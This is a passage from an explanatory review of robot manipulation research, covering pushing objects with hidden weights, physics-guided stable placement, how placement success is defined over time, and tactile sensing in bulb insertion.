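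Murali and Kaboli (2025), in *ArtReg*, tested this on a real robot. They hid a 500 g weight in one of three holes on the underside of 3D-printed objects that weighed 200 to 400 g, so the smooth top looked the same to the camera each time. The robot pushed the object 3 cm, looked at the result, moved its contact point to correct any deviation and pushed again, without ever calculating where the weight was. Touch sensors on the gripper detected when it lost contact.

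With a hidden weight, single objects ended up an average of 3.60 cm from the target, compared with 1.91 cm without it. For objects made of two hinged parts, the error was 2.30 cm without the weight. With the weight, it was 3.57 cm according to the paper's table and 3.82 cm according to its text. Frequent correction therefore makes up for much of what the robot doesn't know about the weight, although the errors with the weight still exceed the controller's 2 cm tolerance. Poor lighting also raised the error for single objects, to 2.97 cm.

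These figures measure only distance across the table, not the object's final heading. An off-centre weight mainly makes an object turn, so the figures may leave out the most likely error. Murali and Kaboli also didn't test the robot without its touch sensors, so the experiment doesn't show how much touch contributed.

### After the gripper opens

Mass also helps determine whether an object stays where the robot puts it. Suppose a 1 kg board, 60 cm long, is balanced across a block 20 cm wide. The robot has to place a box on the board with its centre 25 cm from the middle, which is 15 cm beyond the edge of the block. The board's weight acts 10 cm on the other side of that edge. If the box weighs 250 g, its turning effect about the edge is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 kg·cm, against 1 × 10 = 10 kg·cm for the board, and the board stays in place. If a box with the same shape and target pose weighs 1 kg, its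 turning effect is 15 kg·cm and the board tips over.

Nadeau, Rogel and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Stable Placements via Physics-guided Diffusion Models*, accept a placement only if no objects overlap and all the forces and torques on every object add up to zero. Their program also calculates how hard something could push on each point of a scene before anything moved, and uses this to steer a diffusion model towards sturdier placements. In four test scenes, including a table that tips if the load is too far from its centre, its placements withstood 56% more force than those of an earlier geometric planner, and the program took 47% less time. But it needs every object's mass and friction, which a robot with only a camera would have to guess.

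Other papers define a placement partly by what happens to the object over time. In *Placeit! A Framework for Learning Robot Object Placement Skills* (2025), an object counts as placed only if it stays in contact with its support for a set period and meets a condition on the forces and torques acting on it. *Deformable Contact-Aware 3D Object Placement* (2026) treats the chosen pose as the one at which the robot lets go, and uses a physics simulation to find where the object comes to rest. It accepts the placement if the object settles, stays on the intended support and doesn't drift too far. The simulation is useful for soft surfaces, since a vase released upright on a sofa cushion may sink, lean or fall.

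A real robot can't simulate the effect of a weight it doesn't know, but it can wait after placing an object and look again. In tests of *ImaginationPolicy* (2025, distinct from a similarly named 2024 system), a trial failed if the object fell after being placed or if the robot hit something on the way. The robot passed 95 of 100 trials.

Some objects move after release because of a spring instead of gravity. Li, Yang and colleagues had their robot fit a light bulb into a bayonet socket, which requires pushing the bulb down against a spring and then twisting it to lock. If the robot lets go before the twist is complete, the bulb pops back up. A target for the bulb's position would not distinguish a locked bulb from an unlocked one while the gripper is still holding it down. With the bare pressure sensor, the robot locked the bulb in 15 of 25 trials and failed in the others, sometimes because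 it let go too early. With the rubber domes, which helped it detect when the pins reached the end of their slots, it succeeded in 24.
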